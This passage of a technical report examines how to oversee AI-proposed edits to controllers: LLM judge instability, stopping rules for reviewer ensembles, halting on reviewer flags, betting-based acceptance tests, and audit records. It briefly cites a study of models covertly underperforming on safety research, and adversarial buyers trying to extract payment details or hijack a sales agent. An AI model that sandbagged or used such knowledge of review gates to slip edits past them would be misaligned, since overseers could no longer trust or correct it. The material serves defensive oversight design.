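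Rewording a prompt can also change the verdict. Yagubyan wrote a second prompt with the same meaning and ran each prompt 20 times on ten comparisons with each judge. The majority verdict changed in 5 of 20 cases. More repeats of the first prompt would not have revealed this. Lowering the temperature may not make verdicts more stable. In *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025), one model's instability score on hard pairs was 0.405 at a temperature of 0.1 and 0.415 at 0.9.

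The stated purpose of a task can also matter. *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (OpenAI, November 2026) found that the quality of a model's work varied with how matched tasks were framed, but it did not test controller review.

### Agreement that dissolves

When reviewers discuss an edit, the verdict also depends on when the discussion stops. Ruan, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reaching Agreement Among Reasoning LLM Agents*, give the example of three models working on a problem whose answer is 13. In the first round they answer 17, 17 and 13. After the models read one another's reasoning, the first finds its error, and the answers become 13, 17 and 13. A program that stopped at the first majority would have returned 17.

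Ruan and colleagues end a discussion only after the same answer has held a majority for consecutive rounds. On school mathematics problems, three models reached 85% accuracy when one round with two matching answers was enough to end the discussion, and about 98% when the same answer had to keep its majority for two rounds in a row. Requiring three or four rounds took longer and did not improve accuracy.

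A stopping rule for a review layer has to specify:

- what counts as the same verdict, for instance whether two rejections for different reasons match
- how many members must agree, and for how many consecutive rounds
- how many rounds the discussion may last, and what happens if it reaches that limit
- what happens when a member doesn't answer

An ensemble could accept an edit only if two of three reviewers approve it in two consecutive rounds. If that doesn't happen within five rounds, the current rules stay in force. To save time, Ruan and colleagues' system cancels members still working once enough others agree. This is risky when reviewing a controller, because the slowest reviewer might have objected.

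A verdict that holds for two rounds can still be wrong, because a group that has conformed to a mistake can be very stable. Ruan and colleagues' quality guarantee assumes that a model that reads several answers will produce one at least as good as the best of them. Hussain and Nielbo's experiments, in which models gave up correct answers to match a group, show how often that assumption fails.

### From verdict to action

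A correct and stable verdict still has no effect unless some program acts on it. Wang (2026), in *Why LLM Agents Collapse Without Oversight*, calls the failure to act the enforcement gap. If a reviewer flags a share *p*ᵈ of harmful steps, and the surrounding program halts after a share *p*ᵉ of those flags, then:

share of harmful steps stopped by review = *p*ᵈ × *p*ᵉ

When *p*ᵉ is zero, raising *p*ᵈ from 50% to 90% has no effect. Wang inspected five widely used frameworks for language-model agents and found that, by default, all five record the reviewer's warning and continue.

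In experiments, Wang inserted a harmful step into an agent's plan. The step succeeded in 48.3% of runs when the program only logged the reviewers' warnings, and in 10.8% when any warning from the same reviewers halted the run. Even with logging alone, the step often failed, partly because some agents stopped or gave up on their own. On harmless tasks, halting on any warning wrongly stopped only 4 of 250 runs. The plans in those four runs all contained cautious wording, such as a step to check the user's permission.

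The halt worked only when the program could recognize the verdict. On a separate set of tasks, the harmful step succeeded in 2.5% of runs with GPT-5.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5, but in 47.3% with Grok-4. In 87% of Grok-4's runs, its critique contained no flag that the program recognized.

Wang then compared three ways of turning a written critique into a decision to halt or continue. The first searched the text for 28 keyword patterns. The second gave the critique to a small language model, Qwen2.5-7B, with instructions. The third used the same model after training it on this decision with reinforcement learning. Some of the critiques were ambiguous, including hedged, contradictory and badly formatted ones.

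| Method | Missed halts, clear critiques | Missed halts, ambiguous critiques |
|---|---|---|
| Keyword rules | 11.8% | 15.0% |
| Model with instructions | 1.87% | 2.63% |
| Model after training | 1.84% | 0.71% |

Training reduced missed halts from 57% to 8% on critiques that contradicted themselves, and from 3% to zero on critiques that were confused about scope. But on the scope-confused critiques, the trained model also halted every harmless task, while the model with instructions had halted none. In a review layer, no edit would take effect after such a critique.

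The training reward encouraged this. It gave 10 points for a correct halt and 5 for correctly continuing, and deducted 10 for a missed halt and 3 for a needless one. If the chance of danger is *p*, halting earns 13*p* − 3 points on average and continuing earns 5 − 15*p*, so halting earns more whenever *p* exceeds 8/28, about 29%. A designer should set that threshold deliberately. Needlessly blocking an edit leaves the old rules in force, which usually does little harm, but needlessly stopping a heat pump in a frost could freeze the pipes.

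These results are only a rough guide. Wang generated the critiques from templates because the original experiments hadn't stored the reviewers' text. The results for single types of critique, from 100 cases each, are also inconsistent with the pooled results. If the five types had been equally common, the model with instructions would have missed at least 21% of halts, not 2.63%. Wang's test program also treated any unrecognized reply as permission to continue, whereas a review layer should keep the current rules in that case.

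### Free text or a fixed field

The simplest way to avoid ambiguous critiques is to make the reviewer fill in a field that allows only a few values. Ayyagari first asked Gemini 2.5 Pro for a verdict at the end of ordinary text, and the program failed to find one in about 24% of replies. Many replies hit the length limit before reaching the verdict. With a fixed field, failures fell to almost zero. The 24% rate was unusually high because Ayyagari had set the model's reasoning allowance to the minimum, but even a tenth of that rate would be a nuisance in a controller. The model still wrote its explanation first, so the format didn't force it to decide before reasoning.

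A verdict recorded in a fixed field is easy to read but may not be well founded. Yagubyan's judges usually picked a winner, yet when they scored the same answers separately, the average gap was only 0.19 to 0.36 points out of 10. If a reviewer can only approve or reject, its verdicts will also conceal uncertainty. A third value, "escalate", lets the reviewer pass on uncertain cases, provided the designers decide who receives them and keep the current rules in force until that person answers. The designers also need to count escalations, since a reviewer that escalates everything is no more useful than one that rejects everything.

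The explanation and the field can still contradict each other, for example when the text describes an overload but the field contains "approve". If a second field listed unresolved violations, code could catch some of these cases by rejecting any approval with a listed violation.

### A test protocol for reviewers

*Evaluating the Reliability and Fidelity of Automated Judgment Systems* (2026) tests judges in stages, first for readable output, then for correct verdicts and then for reliability across prompts, and drops those that fail a stage. A similar sequence would suit a review layer:

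1. **Prepare the edits.** Add 40 sound edits to the 40 planted harmful ones, and confirm in a simulator which are which. Include close calls, because a set of obvious disasters would make any reviewer look stable.
2. **Test the program that acts on verdicts.** Send it an approval, a rejection, an escalation, an empty reply, a cut-off reply and an approval with a listed violation. Only the plain approval should let an edit proceed to the remaining checks.
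3. **Repeat identical calls.** Submit each edit ten times with caching off and the same settings as in operation. Record how many edits ever receive two different verdicts, along with the false approvals and false rejections. Ten calls on 40 edits are still only 40 edits, so they don't narrow the uncertainty about edits outside the test.
4. **Change what shouldn't matter.** Write four versions of the prompt that reword the question or reorder the rule sets and verdict options, and run each three times per edit. With step 3, this makes 1,760 calls. An edit whose majority verdict depends on the version should go to a person.
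5. **Rerun after every change.** This includes a new model, prompt, summary routine or serving setup. A smaller weekly run can catch changes that the provider doesn't announce.

The rerun matters even after a minor update. When Ayyagari replaced Claude Sonnet 4.5 with Sonnet 4.6 as the judge, about 5 of 45 pairs of models swapped order in the ranking. An older Gemini version that Ayyagari had planned to include was removed from the platform during the study, so engineers can't count on going back to a model they have already tested.

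Comparing the old and new results edit by edit is more sensitive than comparing totals. Suppose the old model missed 4 of the 40 harmful edits and the new one misses 10, the same 4 plus 6 others. All six changes are for the worse. If better and worse were equally likely, six changes would all go in the same direction only about 3% of the time. That is reason enough to keep the new model out of service until someone has examined those six edits.

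## Fixed formulas and acceptance tests

Retesting catches a reviewer that has become worse, but even a well-tested reviewer will sometimes be wrong. Designers can limit the damage by giving language models less authority. A model can diagnose problems while a fixed formula turns the diagnosis into new settings. Alternatively, a model can propose any edit, but the edit takes effect only if it passes coded tests.

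### A formula that sets the parameters

*Separating Diagnosis from Control* (Zhong, Su and Witbrock, 2026) tests a formula in a simulated care home with 30 residents over 200 days. The simulation has no learned control policy, so its evidence about learned controllers is indirect. Each resident has a loneliness score between 0 and 1. The home has three settings: the intensity of its social events, the loneliness score above which a resident qualifies for visits, and the probability that a qualifying resident gets one.

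Once a week, Llama 3 8B, a small open model from 2024, assesses the residents whose loneliness exceeds 0.6. It rates each resident's risk and gives events and visits a priority between 0 and 1. Code condenses the replies into three numbers: the share of residents at high risk (*r*) and the average priorities for events (*pₑ*) and visits (*pᵥ*). It then applies three rules:

- If *r* > 0.4 and *pₑ* > 0.75, event intensity rises by 0.05 or 0.1 × *pₑ*, whichever is smaller, up to a maximum of 1.5.
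- If *pᵥ* > 0.75, the loneliness threshold for visits falls by 0.02, down to a minimum of 0.4.
- If *pᵥ* > 0.75, the visit probability rises by 0.05, up to a maximum of 0.5.

Anyone with the three numbers can recompute the change. The model influences whether a setting moves but not how far. This is true even of event intensity, because 0.1 × *pₑ* is above 0.05 whenever *pₑ* is above 0.75.

The settings can only move in one direction, because no rule lowers event intensity or cuts back visits. A model that rated everything as urgent would push the visit probability from its initial 0.3 to its limit in four weeks, and the threshold from 0.6 to its limit in ten weeks. The formula slows the effect of a wrong diagnosis but never reverses it, so the limits have to be safe even if every diagnosis is wrong.

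These are the average loneliness scores at the end of the simulation, over four test seeds (different starting networks of friendships):

| Arrangement | Final loneliness |
|---|---|
| No events or visits | 0.717 |
| Fixed settings | 0.674 |
| Diagnosis switches event intensity between two values | 0.680 |
| Diagnosis feeds the formula | 0.607 |
| Model chooses the settings itself | 0.687 |

The formula may have led simply because it provided more visits, though Zhong and colleagues credit its small, consistent steps. In every test run, it lowered the threshold from 0.6 to 0.4, raised the visit probability from 0.3 to 0.5, and left event intensity unchanged. The fixed policy kept the starting values. Nobody tested a fixed policy at 0.4 and 0.5, which would have offered the extra visits from the first day without a language model. It might well have beaten the formula, which took until about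 day 134 to reach one of these limits and day 176 to reach the other.

A sensitivity test supports this explanation. Changing the cutoff for *r* or the cap on each step did not change the result, presumably because both affected only event intensity. Raising the priority cutoffs from 0.75 to 0.85 increased final loneliness on the two seeds tested from 0.636 to 0.680, about the level of the fixed policy. Most of the gain therefore depended on whether a small model's average priority for visits was above 0.75.

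The result for the model that chose the settings itself is also hard to interpret. Code kept the model's choices within the permitted ranges but did not apply the formula's limit on the size of each change. A run with that limit would have separated its effect from the effect of letting the model choose. The gap between 0.687 and the fixed policy's 0.674 could easily be due to chance (*p* = 0.385), and a current model might choose better settings.

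Even well-chosen limits on individual commands can allow bad combinations. In *Evaluating Rollout-Verified Reinforcement Fine-Tuning of a Reasoning Model for Multi-Zone Variable-Air-Volume Control* (2026), a language model commands seven parts of a building's ventilation system every five minutes, and code clips each command to its allowed range. The paper notes that clipping does not guarantee comfort, ventilation or stability. On a hot day, for example, opening the outdoor-air damper wide and nearly closing the chilled-water valve would heat the building, even though each command is within range.

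### Fixed priorities among several models

Coded rules can also settle disagreements among language models. In *A Systematic Approach to Multi-Agent AI from Advanced Regulatory Control Theory*, Nogueira and Skogestad (2026) tried this on dairy-barn ventilation over a four-day scenario. Each feedback loop has its own operator, a Qwen 2.5 7B model that controls one quantity and writes a reason for each command. A coordinator resolves conflicts with selectors, which conventional process control has long used.

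Suppose one operator wants the fans at 30% to control temperature and another wants 50% to control humidity. A MAX selector outputs 50%, whatever arguments the operators make. Where too much air is the danger, engineers would use a MIN selector instead. Selectors resolve conflicts but don't correct errors, so if both operators ask for too little air, a MAX selector will still supply too little.

Nogueira and Skogestad tested two coordinators, a deterministic chain of rules and a Claude model that runs at a slower pace. They state in the abstract that the system resolves every conflict deterministically, whatever the language models write. This is easy to accept for the rule chain, but with Claude as coordinator it can be true only if coded rules make the final decision. The abstract includes no figures comparing the two coordinators, so it gives no reason to prefer Claude to the simpler rule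 chain.

### The parts of an acceptance test

A formula can make only the kinds of change its designers foresaw. If models propose new masks or thresholds, as in the network-defence system, fixed code has to test each proposal. The proposal to cap the Brussels heat pump's compressor at 0.5 between 22:00 and 06:00 shows what such a test involves.

It starts with **matched runs**. Like the network-defence system's stress tests, these put the old and new rules through identical conditions, here the same simulated nights. Discomfort varies far more between a mild night and a frosty one than between two versions of a rule, and matching removes most of that variation. If each result has variance σ² and the paired results have correlation *ρ*, the average difference over *n* pairs has variance:

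2σ²(1 − *ρ*) / *n*

When *ρ* is 0.9, matched runs reach the same precision as unmatched runs in a tenth as many nights. *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates* (Sengupta, 2026) uses the same method for edits to a language-model agent, running the original and edited versions on the same tasks with aligned seeds.

**Safety limits** come next, such as a minimum room temperature of 15 °C. An edit that breaks one fails, however much electricity it saves.

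Other measures can have tolerances. The engineer might accept 2 extra kelvin-hours of discomfort a week in exchange for a quieter night. An average can hide a serious loss in a few cases, so the test should also include cases that the old rules handled well. The gate in *Self-Healing Harness for Runtime Oversight of Agent Self-Modification* (2026) rejects a rule that improves its target measure but worsens another that previously succeeded. The gate's coverage depends on which past cases the designers put in the protected set, so a cap that fails in frosts will pass if the set contains no frosts.

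The test should also require some benefit, since a useless edit easily stays within every tolerance. For the cap, the requirement could be a minimum reduction in compressor noise at night.

**Staged release** then introduces the new rules to the real plant gradually. In the first stage, shadow mode, the old rules stay in control and code records what the new ones would have changed. The record shows how often the cap would have applied, but not how cold the house would have become. The new rules might next control 5 houses out of 100, then all of them.

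When engineers can't replay past cases at all, they have to use a trial release instead of a simulated comparison. *Self-Healing Harness for Runtime Oversight of Agent Self-Modification* describes a gate that activates the rule and keeps it only if the failure that prompted it stops or becomes sufficiently less common. Such before-and-after comparisons favour the edit, because engineers usually write an edit after an unusually bad week, and the next week would probably have been better anyway. Engineers can avoid this problem by leaving some similar houses on the old rules over the same period.

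Finally, **rollback** restores the old rules if operation goes badly. Engineers should define the trigger before release, such as any room below 16 °C, to avoid debating it during a frost. The house may take a day to reheat even though restoring the rules takes seconds. If the policy has kept learning under the new rules, restoring the old ones won't be enough to restore the old behaviour, so the system should save the policy's weights with each rule set.

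### Trials of 26 candidate rules

*Organizational Control Layer* reports one of the more detailed trials of this kind. The system it tests governs language-model agents that negotiate sales, so the evidence about learned controllers is indirect. In the main experiment, a seller agent faced 60 difficult buyers. Some tried to obtain private payment details, others tried to take over the seller's role, and the rest wasted time. The researchers told the seller to give in so that there would be failures to learn from. A language model turned these failures into 26 candidate rules, counting a rule and its revision as one.

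Each candidate then went through six negotiations, three with difficult buyers and three with ordinary ones. The program ran each negotiation with and without the new rule. A candidate passed only if it met all these conditions:

- No violation took place with the new rule.
- The new rule did not increase the number of safe steps blocked.
- The new rule itself stopped at least one violation.
- The system blocked more violations than before, or completed at least as many tasks.

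Three candidates passed, all about payment privacy. Of the 23 that failed, 20 still had violations in their tests, 13 blocked more safe steps and 12 never stopped a violation, with some failing for several reasons. One rejected rule was meant to block replies that accepted a buyer's claims of special authority, such as approval from a chief technology officer. In its test it stopped nothing, and the same three violations occurred with and without it. A reviewer who read only the rule's text might easily have approved it, because it sounds sensible.

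The researchers then ran new negotiations with the rules frozen. The percentages are shares of negotiations:

| Rules in force | Violations, Qwen-plus | False blocks, Qwen-plus | Violations, Claude Sonnet 5 | False blocks, Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules only | 57.0% | 0% | 52.8% | 0% |
| Plus all 26 candidates | 28.9% | 13.3% | 30.6% | 16.7% |
| Plus the 3 that passed | 31.1% | 0% | 25.0% | 0% |

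(Violations are with difficult buyers, false blocks with ordinary ones.)

The 23 rejected rules would have added little or no protection and would probably have blocked some ordinary sales. The evidence for those false blocks is thin, because the Qwen-plus tests used only 15 ordinary buyers, three times each. The 95% interval for the difference in false blocks ran from 46.5 points in favour of the three rules to 19.8 points against them. In negotiations with difficult buyers, the three rules also blocked 10 safe steps with Qwen-plus and 14 with Claude.

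Qwen-plus both enforced the learned rules and judged whether a violation had occurred. The judge wasn't shown which rules were in force, but a violation that Qwen-plus tends to misread could still pass both checks. A separate test avoided this problem by using fixed code as the judge. In that test, a learned rule against duplicate stock orders reduced duplicates from all 12 risky cases to none, and all 12 normal orders went through.

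### How many clean runs are enough

A short formula gives the limit that a run of successes puts on the failure rate. If a rule fails in a share *p* of independent runs, the chance of no failures in *n* runs is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3.0. An engineer therefore needs about 300 clean runs to show that a failure rate is below 1%, and 3,000 to show that it is below 0.1%. Even 1% may be too high, because a controller with a 1% chance of failing on any one night would fail twice on average in a heating season of 200 nights.

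The approximation is poor for very small tests, but the exact calculation is easy. As part of its acceptance test, *Organizational Control Layer* required each candidate rule to have no violations in three negotiations with difficult buyers. A rule that failed in 63% of such negotiations would still pass this part of the test 5% of the time. Every privacy rule had a perfect record in its own test, but in the later tests with Claude, 3 of 12 negotiations with buyers seeking private details had a violation.

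One failure in 300 runs raises the upper bound on the failure rate from 1% to about 1.6%. An engineer who changes the rule to fix that failure has to restart the test runs, because the 299 clean runs tested the old rule.

The runs must also be independent and resemble real operation. Five houses observed for 60 nights provide 300 nights of data, but all five have the same weather. If that winter has one cold spell, the data are weak evidence about other cold spells. Three hundred simulated nights based on ten recorded frosts are not much better, since changing the random seed doesn't create a new frost. Engineers can simulate more frosts, but to estimate the failure rate for a whole season, they then have to weight the results by how often frosts occur.

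### What happens after twenty attempts

A language model can propose edits all day, which creates a different problem. Suppose an acceptance test requires evidence of improvement, and a useless edit has a 5% chance of passing by luck. The chance that at least one of twenty independent useless edits passes is:

1 − 0.95²⁰ = 64%

A useless edit can pass a strict test by luck, and an engineer who sees only the accepted edit would see a rule that passed. The rule may do no harm at first, but it adds to the rules that later edits have to work with. A harmful edit can also pass by luck, though less often than a useless one.

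*PACE* (ZayxShawn, 2026) measured how often small language models that repeatedly edited their own instructions kept edits that didn't help. The usual rule was to keep an edit if it raised the score on the same 40 test problems. When the researcher made sure one real improvement was available, 30 to 42% of the edits accepted under this rule brought no improvement on fresh problems. When no large improvement was available, the rule accepted 13 to 21 edits per run, and 72 to 100% of them brought no improvement.

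If the number of edits is known in advance, engineers can divide the 5% equally among them. With twenty edits, each useless edit has at most a 0.25% chance of passing by luck, and the chance that any of them passes is at most 5%. A pipeline that runs indefinitely needs a schedule whose total stays below 5% however many edits it tests, such as 5% / (*k*(*k* + 1)) for edit number *k*. This gives 2.5% to the first edit, about 0.83% to the second and 0.012% to the twentieth. Sengupta uses a similar schedule. Later edits need much stronger evidence, so testing poor proposals early makes it harder for good ones to pass.

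Repetition can also occur within a single test. If an engineer checks the results after every ten runs and stops as soon as the new rule looks significantly better, each check adds another chance of a false positive. The error rate then rises above 5%, even though there is only one edit.

### Tests that allow checking at any time

An anytime-valid test keeps its error rate no matter how often someone checks the results or when they stop. The version in *PACE* works like a series of bets. The new rule starts with a wealth of 1. After each matched run, its wealth is multiplied by 1.5 if it did better than the old rule, multiplied by 0.5 if it did worse, and left unchanged if the two did equally well. The new rule passes when its wealth reaches 20.

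If the new rule is no better than the old one, it wins at most half of the runs that differ. With exactly half, the average multiplier is (1.5 + 0.5) / 2 = 1, so on average the wealth doesn't grow. If 6% of useless edits reached 20 and stopped there, the average wealth across all useless edits would be at least 0.06 × 20 = 1.2, which is impossible because that average can't exceed 1. At most 5% can therefore ever reach 20, a result called Ville's inequality.

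An edit passes after eight wins in a row, since 1.5⁸ is about 25.6. With one loss, it needs ten wins. A clear improvement therefore passes quickly, and the engineer can stop testing as soon as it does.

Small improvements are harder to detect. With these multipliers, an edit that wins 60% of the differing runs tends to lose wealth, because each loss outweighs more than one win. An edit must win about 63% of them to break even. With multipliers of 1.2 and 0.8, the same 60% edit would gain wealth and need about 150 differing runs to pass. Engineers should therefore choose the size of the bets before the test, based on the smallest improvement worth having.

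When a real improvement was available, the betting test accepted it and nothing else in all five runs. When there was no real improvement to find, it accepted fewer than one edit per run on average. A matched test with a fixed number of cases did about as well, so much of the benefit may come from testing for significance at all rather than from betting. ZayxShawn points out that the 5% guarantee covers each edit separately. With twenty useless edits, the chance of accepting at least one could be up to 64%, unless the acceptance threshold rises with the number of edits.

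*Propose, Don't Judge* (Qu, Chen and Wang, 2026) describes an investment system that raises its acceptance threshold in this way. A program proposes investment factors, which are ways of ranking shares that may predict their returns. A fixed test, which the proposer can't change, then bets on each factor using only market data from after the proposal. To allow for up to 2,000 proposals, the test accepts a first factor on its own only if the bets on it reach a wealth of 40,000. If two factors qualify together, each needs only 20,000. Under the test's assumptions, the expected share of accepted factors with no predictive value is at most 5%, however the proposer behaves.

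The study compared three proposers: a script that goes through the types of factor in order, a bandit (a standard algorithm that favours types with recent successes) and a language model. Each worked with the fixed test and with three weaker ones, which imitate common practice. These are the average numbers of false acceptances in each simulated campaign of seven to ten years, based on real Chinese share prices:

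| Acceptance test | Script | Bandit | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed betting test | 11.7 | 9.4 | 11.7 |
| Significance test, checked daily | 86.2 | 38.4 | 37.4 |
| Betting test whose bar falls with time | 105.2 | 51.0 | 43.5 |
| No test, accepted after 126 days | 196.0 | 189.8 | 78.0 |

A false acceptance here means accepting a factor whose predictive value is too small to cover a standard trading cost. The 5% guarantee applies to factors with no predictive value, so the 11.7 figure doesn't contradict it.

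With the fixed test, changing the proposer had little effect on the number of false acceptances. The language model partly compensated for the weaker tests, but still had at least three times as many false acceptances with them as with the fixed test. It found more good factors than the script and about as many as the bandit. The network-defence study has no such comparison with simpler proposers.

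Unlike the bandit, the language model could also write small programs to diagnose why a factor had stopped working. These programs led to better decisions for three of the six models with usable results and made no clear difference for the other three.

The strict betting test typically took about 500 trading days, or two years, to accept a good factor, and the resulting portfolio had lower risk-adjusted returns than one with no test. Qu and colleagues also tried a more conventional test that checks each factor once, after 500 days, and corrects for the number of factors. With four types of factor, it had 16.4 false acceptances, compared with 11.7 for the betting test. With nine types, it had 41.4, compared with 9.8. The conventional test was still far better than the careless ones, and its portfolio did better than the betting test's.

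The wait depends on how large the improvement is compared with the noise. With the best size of bet, it is roughly:

ln(required wealth) × 2σ² / μ²

Here μ is the average daily advantage and σ is the size of its daily variation. Halving the advantage quadruples the wait. A simulator can run a controller through the same night under two rule sets, whereas investors cannot replay a market day under different conditions. Using the same night makes σ much smaller, and the simulator can run hundreds of nights in an hour.

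The same method can trigger a rollback. Qu and colleagues bet against each accepted factor and withdraw it when the evidence against it is strong enough. A single bet placed at acceptance would react slowly, because it would lose most of its wealth during a long period in which the factor worked. The system therefore starts a new bet every day and adds up the wealth of all the bets. In simulations, it took a median of 204 to 322 trading days to detect that a factor had lost its value. For a heat pump, such a test could detect a slow rise in electricity use, but protection against frost has to come from a simple temperature limit.

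### Tests written by the proposing model

None of these calculations helps if the test cases omit the dangerous conditions. A model that proposes the cap without accounting for frost will probably also omit frost from any tests it writes.

Sengupta counts a model's test only if it fails on the unrepaired software. This excludes tests that always pass and shows that the test detects the existing fault. It doesn't show that the test would detect a new fault caused by the repair. To check that, engineers can insert edits known to be harmful and count how many the tests detect.

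An acceptance procedure should confirm that its tests run and count any that don't as failures. In the *Organizational Control Layer* experiments, another program, ToolGuard, generated checking code and tests for it. The tests relied on an incompatible import, but ToolGuard still produced seven checks, none of which had passed a test. After the researchers corrected the import, 56 tests passed, so the checks were fine in this case.

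The proposing model also shouldn't have access to the test cases. The guarantee in *Propose, Don't Judge* requires that the proposer have no information about the data used to test its proposal. A language model trained on news from the test years might break this condition, so Qu and colleagues don't claim the guarantee for their historical tests of language models. To test a controller, code can generate new weather and faults after the model has submitted its edit.

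### Simulators that differ from the plant

Three hundred simulated runs without a failure give a statistical upper bound on the failure rate in the simulator. Like a formal proof, this bound applies to the real plant only to the extent that the underlying model resembles the plant.

The problem is worse when the same simulator both trains and tests a controller. *A Trans-Domain Digital Twin for Bio-Aware Control of Climate and Energy* (2026) describes a climate simulator that stands in for a cattle barn during training and later predicts the effect of each command before the real barn receives it. If the simulator overestimates how quickly the fans clear stale air, the controller will learn to ventilate too little, and its commands will still pass the test. A second simulator, built by different people from different measurements, would be more likely to expose the error.

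Accurate simulators are expensive. *AI for Control Systems*, a summary of operators' needs by the German research centre DESY, reports that organisations in several sectors wanted to test changes on a realistic model first, but that full simulations of this kind "do not scale economically" across many assets. A practical compromise is to simulate the parts that an edit affects and rely more on staged release for the rest. Results from the first few houses can also test the simulator. If it predicted an indoor temperature of 19 °C on a cold night and the houses fell to 17 °C, its 300 clean runs are weak evidence.

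### Policies that adapt after an edit

An acceptance test measures how the current policy behaves under the new rules, but that behaviour will change if the policy keeps learning. Under the night-time cap, a heat-pump policy might learn to run the compressor at full power from 21:00 to 22:00 to store heat in the floor. The nights would be quieter, as the test predicted, but evenings would be noisier for the neighbours, and the test did not measure evening noise.

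Sengupta tries to allow for such effects in language-model agents. The test subtracts a penalty from the measured improvement, and the penalty grows with the difference between the results under the old and new versions. It also depends on a constant measuring how strongly an edit changes the conditions under which it is judged, which engineers would have to know. Sengupta doesn't prove that the combined method is safe, and left this test out of the live experiments because it took too long to run.

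Freezing the policy is simpler and suits a heat pump that already works well. If the policy has to keep learning, engineers can train a copy under the new rules in the simulator and test that copy as well. They should repeat the acceptance test periodically after release, because the copy and the real policy may learn different things.

### When the old rules are unsafe

Failing closed, as the network-defence system does, is a sensible default only while the old rules are safe. Suppose an old rule stops the heat pump below −15 °C to protect the compressor, the weekend forecast is −20 °C, and a model proposes lowering the limit to −22 °C. If the simulator isn't available or the test needs another day, the old rule will turn off the heating on the coldest night of the year. Sengupta acknowledges that a cautious gate may go indefinitely without accepting an edit.

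Strict safety limits can have the same effect. If the old rules fail in 10 of 300 simulated nights and the new ones in 2, a test that requires no failures will reject the edit and leave the worse rules in place. *Organizational Control Layer* rejected 20 candidates at least partly because violations remained, and some of those candidates may have prevented other violations. Accepting every partial improvement would also be risky, because the two remaining failures might be new and more serious. If the test rejects the edit, the system should also raise an alarm, because the matched runs have shown that the old rules are unsafe.

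A fallback needs tests of its own. DESY describes an organisation whose fibre-optic cable was cut. Someone had specified the wrong capacity for its backup line, so the organisation had a complete outage for two days. Engineers can avoid a similar surprise by running the fallback rules through every new set of test cases, even when nobody has proposed an edit.

The most serious failures need a different fallback from the previous rule set. A heat pump could switch to an ordinary thermostat with an electric heater, which uses more electricity but keeps the pipes from freezing. Engineers would choose the conditions for switching in advance, such as a room temperature below 16 °C or three failed reviews in a row during a frost warning, and test the changeover before winter.

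## Records, human approval and official requirements

An edit that passes its tests may stay in force for years, and an auditor may later need to know what changed, who or what approved it and why, and whether anyone can replay the decision. A log line with the old and new thresholds shows only what changed.

### What to record

| Question | Useful fields |
|---|---|
| What changed? | Name of the rule, old and new values with units, hashes of the full rule sets before and after, time of effect, machines affected |
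| Who or what approved it? | Proposer, every test with its limit and result, every model's verdict, the person who approved and what that person saw |
| Can anyone replay the decision? | Exact prompts and replies, model version and settings, input data, policy weights, simulator version, random seeds |
| Why? | The event that prompted the edit, the measurements cited, the expected effect, the written rationale |

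Anyone with the policy's weights, the simulator and the seeds can rerun a simulated night. A language model's verdict is harder to replay because the same prompt can produce a different one. The record therefore has to include the model's reply itself.

Suppose an ordinary thermostat takes over from a heat-pump policy when the room falls below 17 °C, and a language model proposes raising this threshold to 18 °C. A short record could look like this (all the values are invented):

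| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Record | No. 212, 2 December 2026, 10:42 UTC; hash of record 211: 9e07… |
| Change | Thermostat takeover threshold, 17.0 °C → 18.0 °C |
| Rule set | Version 38 (hash 51bc…) → version 39 (hash c2d8…) |
| Prompted by | Rooms below 17 °C on three nights in houses 2 and 4; data file hash 77a0… |
| Proposed by | Language model, dated version and settings in file 212-a, with prompt and reply |
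| Tests | 300 matched nights, simulator 6.1, seeds 1–300. Nights below 17 °C: 31 → 6. Nights below 16 °C: 0 → 0. Electricity: +1.4% (limit +3%) |
| Model verdicts | A: approve. B: approve. C: reject, "more compressor starts" |
| Approved by | Duty engineer, who opened the change and the test results but not the raw data |
| Release | 5 of 100 houses for 14 days |
| Rollback | Version 38 with policy weights e91f…, if any room falls below 16 °C |
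| Expected effect | At least 50% fewer nights below 17 °C |
| Rationale (generated) | "The floor reheats too slowly after a takeover at 17 °C." |

The record keeps reviewer C's objection even though the edit went ahead. If the compressor later wears out early, an engineer can see that one reviewer warned of this. The expected effect has its own row because engineers can check it against measurements after a month, whether or not the rationale is true.

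The hashes refer to larger files, which the operator also has to keep. *RoboLineage* (2026) describes a record-keeping system for robot training. The structured records took up 68 kibibytes per trial and the raw recordings 72.6 mebibytes, about a thousand times as much. Deleting the recordings would save nearly all the space, but then nobody could check whether anything was missing from a summary.

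### A gate that records every proposal

*The Harness as the Only Mutable Surface* (Akhtyamov, 2026) tested such records in a simulated lending business that edits its own screening rules. The evidence is indirect because the simulation has no learned control policy or language model. A fixed program with a 2% random error rate applies the rules, and a random search proposes the edits.

Akhtyamov's design allows changes only to the harness, meaning the instructions, the logic for using tools and the way the steps fit together. Model weights stay fixed, so an engineer can read every change.

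The business checks the owners of companies that apply for credit. It flags a case if an owner with a relevant listing, such as a formal designation or negative press, holds at least 25% of the company. Partway through each run, the supervisor reinterprets the rule. In some runs the threshold rises, and in others certain listings no longer count. In the hardest runs, the threshold applies to the effective stake along a chain of companies, so owning 50% of a firm that owns 40% of the applicant counts as 20%. After each of these changes, the old rules flag too many cases, and the search is for an edit that fixes this.

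An admission gate tests each proposal on past cases. If an edit corrects *b* cases and spoils *c* of the *n* cases where the targeted kind of error is possible, the improvement is (*b* − *c*)/*n*. The gate admits the edit only if:

- the 95% confidence interval for the improvement lies entirely above zero, and
- no more than 0.5% of the cases that the old rules decided correctly become wrong.

The gate records every proposal before it takes effect, including those it rejects. One recorded proposal was to stop counting formal designations. Among 4,561 cases, this edit removed 287 false alarms and added 4, an improvement of 6.2 percentage points that easily met the first condition. The gate rejected it because it also got wrong 864 (12.9%) of the 6,696 cases that the old rules had decided correctly. After 24 more rejections, the search proposed calculating the effective stake. The gate admitted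 that edit, which cut false alarms by 26.3 percentage points and got wrong only 0.31% of the cases previously decided correctly.

Akhtyamov ran the simulation 90 times with each of several arrangements:

| Arrangement | Edits proposed | Admitted | Harmful edits admitted | Runs that ended up missing over 10% of true cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gate | 7,449 | 144 | 0 | 0 |
| Gate using the old interpretation | 8,490 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
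| No gate, only a count of recent visible errors | 5,353 | 550 | 309 | 49 |

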